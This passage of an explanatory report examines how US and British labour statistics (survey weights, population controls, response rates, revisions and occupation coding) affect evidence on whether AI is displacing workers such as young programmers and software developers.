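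The number of people looking for a first job grew by 40%, from an average of 556,000 in 2023 to 778,000 in October 2026, while total unemployment grew by 16%. However, more than half of first-time jobseekers in 2024 were teenagers. First-time jobseekers made up 41.8% of unemployed teenagers but only 5.1% of unemployed people aged 20 or over, so much of the growth may be unrelated to graduates or office work.

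A larger problem is that most graduates have worked before, but their last job was often outside the field they trained for. Someone who waited tables at college and now can't find work as an analyst counts as an unemployed waiter. She adds to unemployment in occupations with little exposure to AI, which researchers use as the comparison group.

Suppose an exposed occupation and a less exposed one each have a labour force of 1,000, with 30 unemployed in the first (3.0%) and 60 in the second (6.0%). Ten graduates who used to work in the less exposed occupation then start looking for jobs in the exposed one and find none. The official method counts them under their previous occupation, so the rate in the less exposed occupation rises to 6.9% (70 of 1,010) and the other stays at 3.0%. If the survey classified them by the work they were looking for, the rate in the exposed occupation would rise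 to 4.0% and the other would stay at 6.0%. The choice of method therefore determines whether unemployment appears to have risen in the exposed occupation or in the less exposed one.

Employers can also shift job losses from one occupation to another. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give the example of a company with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI does a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so the company gives her some of the others' work and needs fewer less skilled workers. The worker who loses a job then comes from an occupation that AI may not affect directly. Eckhardt and Goldschlag look for such shifts by comparing industries, and find that total employment in the industries with the most exposed workers has grown steadily since the pandemic. They warn that effects on new hires would be hard to detect with this comparison.

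These results are good evidence that, up to early 2025, AI had not caused widespread unemployment among people already working in exposed occupations. They are much weaker evidence about people trying to enter those occupations, the group for which the payroll and hiring studies find the largest falls.

### People who count as employed but have lost work

A graduate who gives up on office work and takes a job in a café is classed as employed in all six rates from U-1 to U-6. Economists call such people underemployed. If 30 of the 750 employed people in the invented group had made this change, the unemployment, participation and employment rates would all stay the same. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, about four in ten recent US graduates work in jobs that do not require their degree. That figure alone is not evidence of displacement, since many graduates worked in such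 jobs before generative AI existed. A rise concentrated among people who trained for exposed occupations would be more informative.

Shorter hours are easier to see, because U-6 includes people who want full-time work but worked fewer than 35 hours for an economic reason. There were 4.8 million in October 2026. About two thirds cited slack work or business conditions, and about a quarter could find only part-time work. The number rose by 339,000 in October and fell by 384,000 in November, so a single month's change means little. Because U-6 counts people rather than hours, a support agent whose week shrinks from 40 hours to 34 adds as much to it as one whose week shrinks to 5. An agent who goes from 45 hours to 36 adds nothing, because 36 is above the 35-hour cutoff.

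Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records, as the Foundation for American Innovation describes. They found that AI adoption had essentially no effect on hours or earnings, and so no sign of losses that employment counts would miss. The result covers only employees, not the self-employed or people who never found a job.

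Freelancers can lose most of their income and still count as employed. A self-employed person counts as employed if she worked at least one hour in her business during the reference week, even if the business earned nothing or ran at a loss. A copywriter who is laid off and decides to go freelance can count as employed before she has earned anything, since an hour spent looking for her first clients is enough. U-6 will include her if she works fewer than 35 hours because business is slow and wants full-time work, but not if she fills a 40-hour week with badly paid assignments.

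Earnings figures don't fill this gap, because the household survey's monthly earnings data leave out the self-employed. The employer survey omits the 9.4 million self-employed Americans who haven't set up a company. Someone with a regular job who freelances in the evenings is classified by her main job, so losing all her freelance clients would not change her recorded occupation or employment status.

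Evidence on freelance work therefore comes from online platforms and company spending. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a study of each. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding on a large global freelancing platform fell by 21% relative to those for manual work within months of ChatGPT's release. Postings for illustration and other image work fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Stevens found that companies spent a smaller share of their budgets on freelancers as they spent more on AI, and that more than half of the companies that hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped by 2025.

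The platform result is more convincing, because postings fell soon after the new tools appeared and the fall was concentrated in work the tools can do. The spending result is harder to interpret because companies often hire freelancers for a single project, so many would have stopped within three years anyway, and other companies may have started. Neither result shows how many freelancers lost income or how many of them were American. A fall of a fifth in postings could mean that many freelancers lost a little work or that a few lost nearly all of theirs. Either way, most of them would probably still count as employed.

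### Why benefit claims do not count the unemployed

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey that has no question about unemployment benefits. A count of people receiving benefits would leave out those still out of work when their benefits run out, and BLS notes that many more are not eligible, apply late or never apply.

Far more people may be unemployed than qualify for unemployment benefits. In October 2026, 45% of unemployed Americans had lost a job or finished a temporary one. The rest had quit, were returning to the labour force or were looking for a first job, and people in these groups usually do not qualify.

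The two sources can also classify the same person differently in the same week. Someone laid off on Wednesday of the reference week can file a claim on Thursday, but the survey counts her as employed because she worked three days that week. If she later stops looking for work, she is no longer counted as unemployed, but her claim remains in the record. The rise in claims from exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area is therefore evidence of more layoffs there, but it does not measure how many people in those occupations are unemployed.

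## Survey samples, weights and revisions

The BLS figure of 7.07 million unemployed Americans in October 2026 is an estimate, scaled up from interviews with a sample of households. Such estimates contain two kinds of error. Noise is the random error that comes from interviewing some households and not others, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias pushes the estimate in one direction, so a larger sample of the same kind doesn't remove it.

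### From respondents to a national total

The Census Bureau conducts the monthly household survey for BLS. The sample has about 60,000 households, of which roughly 69% respond. With about two people aged 16 or over per household, the responses cover some 85,000 people in a population of 276 million. Each respondent therefore represents about 3,200 people on average, and the number a respondent represents is called their weight.

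Weights differ between respondents because some groups respond less than others. To correct for this, the Census Bureau estimates the number of people of each age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, starting from the last census and allowing for births, deaths and migration. Statisticians adjust the weights until the weighted sample matches these estimates, which they call population controls. The controls cover both the size of the population and its composition (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2025*, 2025).

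A change in the population controls can look like a change in employment. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people aged 22 to 25, 80 belong to one demographic group and 20 to another, and each respondent initially has a weight of 1,000. The statisticians then learn that they missed many immigrants and raise their estimate of the smaller group from 20,000 people to 24,000, so the weight of each of its 20 respondents rises to 1,200.

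| | Larger group, respondents | Smaller group, respondents | Estimate, old controls | Estimate, new controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In exposed occupations | 32 | 2 | 34,000 | 34,400 |
| In other occupations | 28 | 13 | 41,000 | 43,600 |
| Not working | 20 | 5 | 25,000 | 26,000 |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100,000 | 104,000 |

Nobody has changed jobs, but estimated employment rises by 3,000. The employment rate stays at 75%, so comparing rates correctly shows no change. Comparing occupations is riskier, because estimated employment grows by 1.2% in exposed occupations and 6.3% in the others. Exposed employment therefore ends up about 5% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The exposed share of employment also falls, from 45.3% to 44.1%, so using percentages does not always solve the problem.

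### Revised migration estimates

A similar change affected the 2024 American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's yearly survey of about 3.5 million addresses. The bureau found that its population estimates had missed many refugees, asylum seekers and other humanitarian migrants who arrived between 2022 and 2024. It changed its method and used the new estimates for the 2024 survey, but the 2023 results still reflected the old ones.

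The American Community Survey's total population rose by 5.2 million from 2023 to 2024, according to the Census Bureau's *Guidance for Comparing the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates* (2025). Only 3.3 million of this was actual growth. The other 1.9 million were people whom a new estimation method added to the 2023 population. If they were as likely to work as everyone else, they would add about 0.9 million to measured employment without anyone being hired.

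The Census Bureau's *Population Controls and Other Methodology for the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates* advises users to compare "percentages, means, medians, and rates rather than estimates of population totals" whenever possible. This advice is hard to follow in displacement research, because the number of people employed in an occupation is a total.

The revision also changed some workers' weights more than others. The bureau ties the weight of each householder, the main person in a household, to its count of housing units, which changed much less than the population. Most of the adjustment therefore fell on other household members, such as young adults living with their parents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that 73% of young workers in the least exposed occupations are not householders, compared with 62% in the most exposed. Using plain counts of respondents instead of weighted totals widens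 the ACS gap in young workers' employment growth between these groups from 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Plain counts don't correct for who responds, so they are not necessarily more accurate, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the weights.

The CPS has the same problem every January, when BLS introduces new population controls without revising earlier months, so corrections that built up over several years appear in a single month. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year* notes that the official population usually grows by 120,000 to 220,000 a month, but fell by at least 650,000 in three of the four Januaries before the pandemic.

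In January 2026, new population controls lowered measured employment by 1.4 million and the employment rate by 0.5 percentage points, according to BLS, but did not change the unemployment rate. Without the new controls, employment would have risen by about 1.3 million over the year to November 2026 instead of falling by 123,000, and the employment rate would have risen by about 0.2 points instead of falling by 0.3.

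### How few young programmers the survey reaches

Even with perfect weights, the household survey is too small to follow narrow groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a month's sample. For a small group like this, a rough margin of error for its estimated size is:

margin of error (90% confidence) ≈ 1.645 ÷ √(number of respondents)

With 36 respondents, the estimate would be about 115,000 young developers, give or take 27%.

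| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Respondents a month | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 23 to 48 | ±34% to ±24% |
| Customer service representatives | 30 to 63 | ±30% to ±21% |
| Home health aides | 17 to 41 | ±40% to ±26% |

The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the formula assumes a simple random sample of people, but the survey selects whole households, often near one another. Estimates for these occupations commonly move by 20% or more from one month to the next.

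Averaging over a year reduces the margin of error less than twelve independent samples would, because households stay in the survey for four months, leave for eight and return for four. Twelve monthly samples of 36 young developers contain 432 responses but only about 120 different people. The margin of error is about 15% for the yearly average and about 21% for the change between two separate years. The survey could therefore miss a 19% fall in the number of young developers, the same size as the shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in payroll records for young workers across exposed occupations.

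Larger groups give more reliable results. A fifth of the labour force is about 11,000 respondents a month, enough to estimate an unemployment rate of 3% to within about 0.3 percentage points. With yearly averages, the margin of error for the difference between two such groups' changes in unemployment is about 0.4 points. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's gap of 0.64 points between the least and most exposed workers is therefore probably more than noise. SIEPR's gap of 0.08 points is far too small to show which group did worse.

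### Two counts of American jobs

The two monthly US surveys have recently given different estimates of total employment growth. Crane and Soto (2026) point out in *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study of programmers, that employment grew by 0.3% in the CPS and 1.2% in the employer survey between March 2023 and March 2024. The employer survey's figure is probably closer to the truth, because BLS has since checked it against nearly complete administrative records.

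Outdated population controls explain at least part of the gap. The household survey understated the 2024 population by 2.9 million, or 1.1%, according to *Federal Statistics* (June 2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The likely cause was that recent immigration is hard to measure. The error lowered the employment total but had little effect on unemployment rates.

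The gap widened after the pandemic, at about the time generative AI spread. An occupation that kept growing as fast as the whole economy would therefore appear to have slowed down, and a researcher could mistake this for displacement by AI.

Crane and Soto correct for it by taking each occupation's share of employment from the CPS and multiplying it by total employment from the employer survey:

corrected employment = (occupation's CPS employment ÷ total CPS employment) × total employment in the employer survey

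Suppose an occupation makes up 2% of all jobs in both years, and the CPS total rises from 160 million to 160.5 million. Its uncorrected employment grows from 3.20 million to 3.21 million, or 0.3%. If the employer survey's total rises from 155 million to 156.9 million, its corrected employment grows from 3.10 million to 3.14 million, or 1.2%.

Crane and Soto call the adjustment fairly crude. It corrects the total but assumes that the CPS has the right mix of occupations. If the missing immigrants worked mostly in construction and care, the survey overstates the share of office workers, and the correction doesn't fix this because it spreads the missing workers proportionally across all occupations.

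A comparison of two groups within the CPS doesn't need this correction if the survey understates both by the same percentage, because the error cancels out in the kept-pace shortfall. Neither the comparison nor the correction would remove an error in the mix of occupations.

### Fewer people answer

GAO reports that between October 2015 and September 2025, the response rate fell from 87% to 69% in the household survey and from 62% to 42% in the employer survey. Bad winter weather cut the household rate to 64.3% in January 2026, according to *January 2026 Jobs Report*, Voice for Liberty's summary of the BLS release.

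The clearest effect of falling response rates is more noise in the estimates. With the same number of households approached, a fall in the response rate from 87% to 69% widens margins of error by about 12%. The loss of precision is modest for national figures but makes small groups even harder to follow. In April 2025, BLS relaxed its precision requirement for the household survey. The survey must now be precise enough for a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant, up from 0.2 points. BLS officials told GAO that falling response rates had led to the change.

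The employer survey has become less detailed. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2025, BLS reduced its target for published monthly estimates from 25,450 to 22,900. It no longer reports employment in some small industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing.

A low response rate biases the unemployment rate only if employed and unemployed people differ in how likely they are to respond. Suppose a labour force of 1,000 people includes 50 who are unemployed. If 70% of each group respond, the survey counts 35 unemployed and 665 employed people, and the rate is correctly 5%. If response among the unemployed then falls to 60%, the survey counts only 30 of them, and the rate appears to drop to 4.3%. Falling response could create a false AI effect only if it changed differently among people in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

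The American Community Survey provides direct evidence that respondents differ from nonrespondents. By linking the survey's sample to administrative records, the Census Bureau found that 42% of responding households in 2024 included a married person, compared with 38% of the whole sample. The difference had grown slightly since 2023. These figures are unweighted. Weighting may reduce the bias, but the population controls do not include marital status.

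The evidence so far suggests little bias in the CPS unemployment rate. Census Bureau and BLS staff found no meaningful effect from the sharp fall in response at the start of the pandemic, and the Census Bureau study also found no significant bias between 2017 and 2019. However, GAO notes that the studies it reviewed did not cover the years after 2021, which matter most for generative AI. Census officials told GAO that they planned to publish an analysis of 2020 to 2024 in May 2026. Even if that analysis finds little bias in the national unemployment rate, figures for young people or particular occupations could still be biased.

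The public knows less about bias in the employer survey. BLS estimates it every year but has not published the results. Officials said that they have trouble matching survey answers to administrative records and that the figures have not gone through the agency's quality checks, so publishing them could mislead users. BLS has commissioned a new study, due in 2026. GAO recommended that BLS explain its method and publish a summary of the size and direction of any bias, and BLS generally agreed.

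GAO's overall assessment was fairly positive. BLS met its accuracy goals from fiscal year 2020 to 2025, although it temporarily relaxed one of them during the pandemic. Of the 14 data users and experts whom GAO interviewed, 12 considered the jobs report accurate enough for economic policy and business decisions. But those decisions mostly depend on national totals, and accuracy at that level is weak evidence that the data can detect a change among young programmers.

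BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let people answer the household survey online from 2027, though officials warned that tight funding may delay this. The online option could raise response rates and lower costs, but it could also create a break in the data, because people may answer differently online. One expert also expected online respondents to be younger and more likely to be in the labour force. If youth employment changed at the same time as the switch, researchers would need to check whether the switch explained the change before attributing it to AI.

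### A missing month and three abolished committees

CPS interviewers collected no household data for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down from October 1 to November 12. Crane and Soto fill the gap by interpolating between September and November. This is reasonable for a slow trend, but it cannot show anything that happened only in October. The gap is a bigger problem for studies that follow the same people from month to month, because they lose two comparisons, September to October and October to November.

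The Departments of Labor and Commerce also abolished three committees of outside experts and data users in early 2025, following an executive order. The departments said the committees had fulfilled their purpose. Two had advised only BLS, and the third also advised the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Committee members had discussed the online version of the household survey and changes to how BLS estimates jobs at new businesses.

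BLS officials acknowledged to GAO that losing the committees would make it harder for the agency to get some technical advice and to learn what private-sector users need. They said they were not preparing a plan to replace the committees because resources were limited and maintaining data quality came first. GAO recommended that BLS develop such a plan. The loss of the committees makes mistakes in future changes to the surveys more likely to go unnoticed, but it is not evidence of bias or noise in existing figures.

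### Payroll revisions and the dismissal of a commissioner

BLS revises its estimates from the employer survey because many employers report late. In 2024, about 60% of participating employers reported in time for the first estimate and 90% by the third, two months later. In its annual benchmark revision, BLS also revises its figures to match unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs.

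In an example from GAO, BLS first estimated that employment grew by 187,000 in July 2023, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000. Before benchmarking, estimates of monthly growth have a margin of error of about 130,000 at 90% confidence, so changes of this size are normal.

In August 2025, BLS cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000, and President Trump dismissed the agency's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Trump said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. McEntarfer's predecessor, a Trump appointee, called the dismissal groundless. The revisions were large compared with monthly job growth, but each was less than 0.1% of total payroll employment. GAO found that BLS met its goal for monthly revisions that fiscal year.

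The benchmark revisions provide better evidence of bias because they compare the survey with a count of almost all jobs. BLS lowered its employment estimate by 0.4% for March 2024 and by 0.5% for March 2025. The second revision removed 898,000 jobs, a small share of total employment, but the estimate of job growth during 2025 fell by more than two thirds, from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Voice for Liberty.

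Two large downward revisions in a row suggest that the survey was overestimating employment during this period, rather than just being noisy. One likely source of the error is the model BLS uses to estimate jobs at businesses that have just opened or closed. The model relied on past patterns, which made it less accurate when the economy changed direction. In February 2026, BLS changed it to use current survey responses as well.

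None of this implies manipulation. The Roosevelt Institute argues that revisions are "a sign of accuracy" because BLS publishes its methods and corrects its estimates as better data arrive. CEPR, a Washington think tank, considered the expected 2025 revision larger than anyone would like but attributed it to the difficulty of measuring employment in a large economy.

The revisions have little direct effect on evidence about AI that comes from comparing occupations. If the total is revised down, Crane and Soto's correction would lower every occupation's estimate by the same proportion, so the comparisons would not change. The revisions matter more for arguments that attribute weak overall job growth to AI, because the first estimate of that growth may be badly wrong.

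### Britain's Labour Force Survey

Response rates have fallen much further in Britain. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Labour Force Survey, the British counterpart of the CPS. By the third quarter of 2023, the survey's response rate was about 17%. In October, ONS suspended the survey's main employment and unemployment estimates and temporarily published substitutes based on payroll tax records and benefit claims. ONS resumed the survey estimates in February 2024 with new weights, but labelled them "official statistics in development", which means users should treat them with caution.

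Bank of England officials complained that the poor data made it harder to set interest rates. ONS responded by resuming face-to-face interviews, enlarging the sample and continuing work on a replacement survey that people would mainly answer online.

For the same number of households approached, a response rate of 17% makes margins of error about twice as wide as the 69% rate in the United States does. Bias is the greater worry, because the weights make each household that responds also represent about five that did not. The survey and the tax records have also at times shown employment moving in opposite directions, though differences in whom they cover may explain some of this.

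British payroll tax records cover nearly all employees and are available by age and industry, but they do not record occupation. A researcher following young people in exposed occupations has to use the Labour Force Survey, or job advertisements and online professional profiles, which have their own biases. If the survey showed no fall in young people's employment in these occupations during its worst period, that would be weak evidence that AI had no effect, and a sudden fall would be equally weak evidence of displacement unless another source confirmed it.

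## How jobs are sorted into occupations

Most evidence on AI and employment compares occupations, so it depends on how people assign jobs to occupations. All federal agencies that publish occupational statistics must use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), according to BLS's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. Applying it takes judgement, and people often classify the same job differently.

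### From a survey answer to a code

Suppose a woman tells a household survey interviewer that she is a software engineer who writes and tests code for a bank. The interviewer records her job title and usual duties. An analyst then uses these answers to assign the job one of the Census Bureau's occupation codes, which are somewhat less detailed than those in the SOC.

The analyst should be classified by her duties, not her title. BLS's *Computer Programmers* describes programmers as people who write, modify and test code, turning developers' designs into instructions for a computer. Her answer fits that description. If she had also mentioned designing the software, "software developer" would fit better. BLS adds that the two jobs overlap in some businesses.

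Many survey answers are too short to show which occupation a person belongs in. Crane and Soto examined a public sample of job descriptions from the 2018 American Community Survey. Analysts had classified people who described their duties as "write code" or "computer programmer" as software developers, but someone "developing software/online for companies" as a computer programmer. They also classified people whose stated duties were "sales" and "public and congressional affairs" as software developers, perhaps because they relied on job titles.

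In the employer survey of occupations (OEWS), the bank would choose her occupation. A payroll company's records would contain the bank's own title for her job, if any, and a researcher would have to match it to an occupation code. She could therefore be classified as a programmer in one source and a developer in another.

This may help explain why official counts of programmers differ so much. The household survey showed roughly 350,000 in early 2025, while BLS's 2024 count, which relies mainly on employers' reports, was 121,200.

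### How often analysts disagree

Analysts who classify the same job description choose different occupation codes 25% to 50% of the time, according to a 1992 study by Mathiowetz cited in *Reconciling Occupational Mobility in the Current Population Survey* (vom Lehn, Ellsworth and Kroff, 2020). The 2020 paper gives the example of an academic economist who writes papers, teaches and does administrative work. An analyst could reasonably classify this person as an economist, a college teacher, a technical writer or an education administrator.

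*Confused about Careers?* (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025) reports that Mathiowetz also found that analysts' errors matter two to five times as much as respondents' errors. The paper's own estimates show that analysts are more likely to confuse two occupations when their tasks are similar.

The count of programmers is especially vulnerable to such errors because software developers are a similar but much larger group. In 2022 there were nearly five software developers for every programmer in the household survey. If analysts moved 1% of developers to the programmer code, the count of programmers would rise by almost 5% without anyone changing jobs.

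### Carrying forward last month's code

Before 1994, analysts classified each person's job from scratch every month. Interviewers now ask whether people still have the same employer and duties, and if so, the previous month's code carries forward. Errors in occupation and industry codes were the main reason for the change, according to Fujita, Moscarini and Postel-Vinay (2023). Codes carry forward only within each run of four monthly interviews. After the eight-month break between runs, an analyst classifies the job from scratch.

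Suppose 1,000 people never change jobs, and analysts have a 10% chance of choosing the wrong code each time. Ignoring the few people who get the same wrong code twice, the share who appear to change occupation between two independent classifications is:

false switching = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

Under the old method, about 190 people would appear to switch occupations every month. Under the new one, nobody appears to switch during the first four months, but 190 people appear to switch over the eight-month break. Carrying codes forward also preserves mistakes, so about 100 people have the wrong code at any time.

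Estimates of how many workers switch occupations vary widely. For 2018, vom Lehn and colleagues find that 23% to 45% of workers changed occupation within a year when they compare occupation codes assigned a year apart, but only 2% to 5% did when they use a single interview that asks about both this year's job and last year's. They estimate that true switching between 1980 and 2018 was about 70% higher than the single-interview method suggests, which implies a rate of roughly 5% to 7%.

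Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues use the 1994 change in method to estimate how often analysts confuse each pair of occupations. Correcting for these errors lowers the yearly rate of occupation switching from 45% to about 20%. Among people who changed employer, the rate falls from over 60% to about 50%. The two studies' corrected rates are far apart, so the true rate is uncertain, but both imply that more than half of the switches recorded are false when codes are assigned a year apart.

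Vom Lehn and colleagues show that false switches are more common among young workers and became more common over time. Researchers studying AI could therefore mistake coding errors for a rise in the number of young people leaving exposed occupations. This bias probably does not explain Eckhardt and Goldschlag's result, because they found that exposed workers had become less likely to move to less exposed occupations.

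Carrying occupation codes forward can also hide real change. A programmer who gradually moves from writing programs to checking programs written by AI may tell the interviewer each month that her duties are the same. Her occupation code would then stay the same until her job is next classified independently.

### Programmers and software developers

In March 2025, news reports described a collapse in programming jobs. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that the yearly average number of computer programmers had fallen by 27.5% since about 2023, to its lowest level since 1980. The figures came from a Washington Post analysis of the household survey.

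The fall is too large to be sampling noise. The survey reaches roughly 110 to 150 programmers a month, which gives a margin of error of about 11% for a change between two yearly averages. The fall was also much faster than the earlier decline, when the number of programmers took about two decades to drop by a third from its peak above 700,000 in the early 2000s.

Software developers did much better. Their number reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, more than 400,000 higher than when ChatGPT came out, as Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*. Combining the two occupations turns a steep fall into growth:

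| | Around 2022–23 | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 480,000 | 350,000 | −27.5% |
| Software developers | 2.1 million | 2.5 million | +19% |
| Both | 2.58 million | 2.85 million | +10% |

The latest figures are from early 2025 for programmers and February 2026 for developers, so the combined change is approximate.

The table is consistent with two accounts. If employers retitled 130,000 programmers as developers, nobody lost a job, and only about 270,000 of the additional developer jobs were new. If no one was retitled, 130,000 programming jobs disappeared while employers created 400,000 developer jobs, possibly for other people. Following individual workers could in principle show which happened, but analysts tend to confuse occupations as similar as programmer and developer.

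AI may cause some job retitling. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and argue that AI compresses the middle layer. Programmers' official duties are mostly in that layer, while developers also decide what to build. A programmer who hands the coding to AI and takes on design work has lost tasks but not her job, and an analyst would be right to give her a new occupation code. BLS also expects some of programmers' more skilled tasks to shift to developers.

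Bessen attributes the growth in the number of developers to demand for software rising faster than productivity. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year between 2022 and 2025, up from 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022, but total software output grew by about 9.3% a year. This explains how AI could make developers more productive without reducing their number, but it does not show that their number grew as fast as it would have without AI.

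### A wider group of coders

Crane and Soto address that question by using a group wide enough to include both occupations. O*NET rates how important programming is to most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5, and Crane and Soto define "coders" as people in occupations that score at least 2.76. These occupations made up 3.7% of employment in 2022, or about 5.8 million jobs.

The cut-off strongly affects who counts. Computer and information systems managers narrowly miss it with a score of 2.75, while a combined category of computer scientists and web developers, which makes up a third of the group, narrowly passes with 2.78.

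Software developers, another 37% of the group, are included only because Crane and Soto overrode their score. O*NET has no programming score for them, and a statistical model that predicts scores from task lists gave them 2.28, because their official tasks barely mention coding. Crane and Soto then used a second model to classify the job descriptions from the 2018 survey. It classified 28% of developers' descriptions as programming, which was lower than the 73% for programmers but higher than the share for almost any other occupation. They therefore set developers' score to 4. This was sensible, because many of the remaining descriptions just said "develop software", which the model did not count as programming.

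They then estimate how the growth of coder employment changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using 133 months of household survey data that they scale to the employer survey's total:

log employment = starting level + trend + jump after release + change in trend after release

Before the release, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year. Afterwards it kept growing, but 3.9 percentage points more slowly, at about 1% a year.

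### Separating occupations from industries

Coders might have done badly only because they work in industries that were struggling for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. Crane and Soto therefore split an occupation's growth into two parts. The between-industry part is the growth it would have had if it had kept a constant share of each industry's jobs. The within-industry part captures changes in those shares:

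between = sum of (industry's share of the occupation × industry's growth)

within = sum of (industry's share of the occupation × (occupation's growth in that industry − industry's growth))

In an invented example, 60 coders work at software companies and 40 at banks. Employment falls by 5% at software companies and rises by 5% at banks.

| | Coders before | Coders after | Coders' growth | Industry growth | Between | Within |
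|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies | 60 | 54 | −10% | −5% | −3 | −3 |
| Banks | 40 | 40 | 0% | +5% | +2 | −2 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | −6% | | −1 | −5 |

Changes in the two industries' sizes account for only 1 of the 6 lost jobs. The other 5 were lost because both industries now employ fewer coders relative to their size.

Crane and Soto use the between-industry part as a benchmark for how coder employment should have grown. They exclude coders from their measure of each industry's growth, because otherwise a fall in coders would lower the benchmark. The final column below shows how much coders' growth slowed relative to this benchmark. All figures are approximate percentage points a year.

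| | Growth before ChatGPT | Change afterwards | Change relative to benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Industries where over 10% of workers are coders | 6.1 | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| Other industries | 3.9 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Industry conditions therefore explain only a small part of the overall slowdown. For comparison, Crane and Soto repeat the test on the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and find no significant change. If they include coders when measuring industry growth, the slowdown is 2.2 points instead of 3.2.

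The method assumes that, without a shock specific to coders, industries would have kept employing them as a constant share of their workforce. This was not quite true even before ChatGPT, when coder employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the benchmark. Afterwards, the gap was about 4 points.

Crane and Soto also apply the method to earlier technologies. Bank teller employment was roughly flat after 1980, but it would have grown a lot if tellers had kept their share of banking jobs. The method correctly shows that cash machines replaced some of tellers' work, but it can't show how many teller jobs the machines also created by making new branches cheaper to open. It would likewise miss coding jobs that exist because AI helped software companies grow.

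### What the 3-point slowdown means

A slowdown of 3 points a year over three years amounts to about 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many potential coders probably found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve more coding, and AI may have raised demand for workers elsewhere.

Crane and Soto also can't rule out other causes that affect coders in particular. A tax change in 2022 required companies to spread deductions for research spending, including developers' salaries, over several years. But the slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where this change probably mattered less. The timing is unclear too. The gap between coders and the benchmark widens noticeably only in mid-2024, but a statistical test puts the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Crane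 and Soto suspect that the test detected the end of the pandemic rather than an effect of AI.

Even if AI is the cause, employers may have slowed hiring because they expected it to make coders more productive, not because it already had. The trend in coders' average wages did not change in 2022.

The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder:

| Group | Change relative to benchmark | Standard error |
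|---|---|---|
| Half the size | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| A quarter smaller | −2.8 | 0.5 |
| Main group | −3.2 | 0.6 |
| A quarter larger | −1.9 | 1.1 |
| Larger still | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| Main group without software developers | −4.2 | 0.9 |

Every estimate is negative, but the main group shows a larger slowdown than any of the smaller or larger groups made by moving the cut-off. The estimate for the half-size group becomes positive, at 1.7 points, when 2022 and 2023 are left out. Crane and Soto see the weaker results as support for their method, because they designed the main group to be large enough to measure and focused enough to show an effect. That is possible, but a result that was partly luck would also weaken when the cut-off moved. The override for software developers does not explain the slowdown, which is larger when they are left out.

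### Revisions and crosswalks

Jobs change faster than the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The Congressional Research Service notes that data scientists had no SOC code until the 2018 revision and were previously part of "Mathematical Occupations – All Other". Their early growth therefore appeared as growth in a leftover category. Newer jobs such as large language model engineer are still missing or lack detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications*.

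The US government asked for comments on the next version of the Standard Occupational Classification in June 2024, plans to announce the final list in 2027, and will start using it in 2028, according to BLS's *2028 SOC Revision*. Many other countries use the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which is also the EU standard, according to *The importance of occupation coding quality*. Its current version dates from 2008 and it is revised on its own timetable, so comparing countries can require converting between classifications even when neither country has changed its codes.

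Researchers use crosswalks to convert data from one list of occupations to another. This is easy when only an occupation's code changes, but harder when one occupation splits into several. Suppose an old category contains 1,000 people in both 2018 and 2022, while the number of data scientists among them doubles from 150 to 300. A new list then gives data scientists their own code. If a crosswalk uses the 2022 share of 30% to divide the earlier data, the converted data show 300 data scientists in both years and therefore no growth.

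Crosswalks also make the scores that researchers attach to occupations less precise. Crane and Soto map about 1,000 O*NET occupations to 525 in the household survey, averaging the scores when several occupations merge. Web developers have the second-highest programming score in O*NET, 4.12, but the combined category that includes them scores only 2.78. To extend the series back before 2020, when the household survey adopted the 2018 codes, Crane and Soto need another conversion, with weights from later years.

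Crosswalks cannot always make data comparable after occupation codes change. Mitnik and Cumberworth (2016) describe how the US census changed its codes so much between 1970 and 1980 that many researchers considered it very difficult or impossible to measure social class consistently across the two decades. The 2028 revision need not be as disruptive, but it will come while researchers are trying to measure AI's effects. A sudden change in the data for an exposed occupation that year could result from the new classification rather than from AI.

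### Why the employer survey of occupations reacts slowly

OEWS avoids some of these errors because employers, who know what their staff do, report the occupations. Its sample is also much larger than the household survey's. But BLS uses it to publish estimates for over 800 occupations, including for individual states and metropolitan areas. One year of responses would be too small a sample for many of these estimates, so BLS pools three years.

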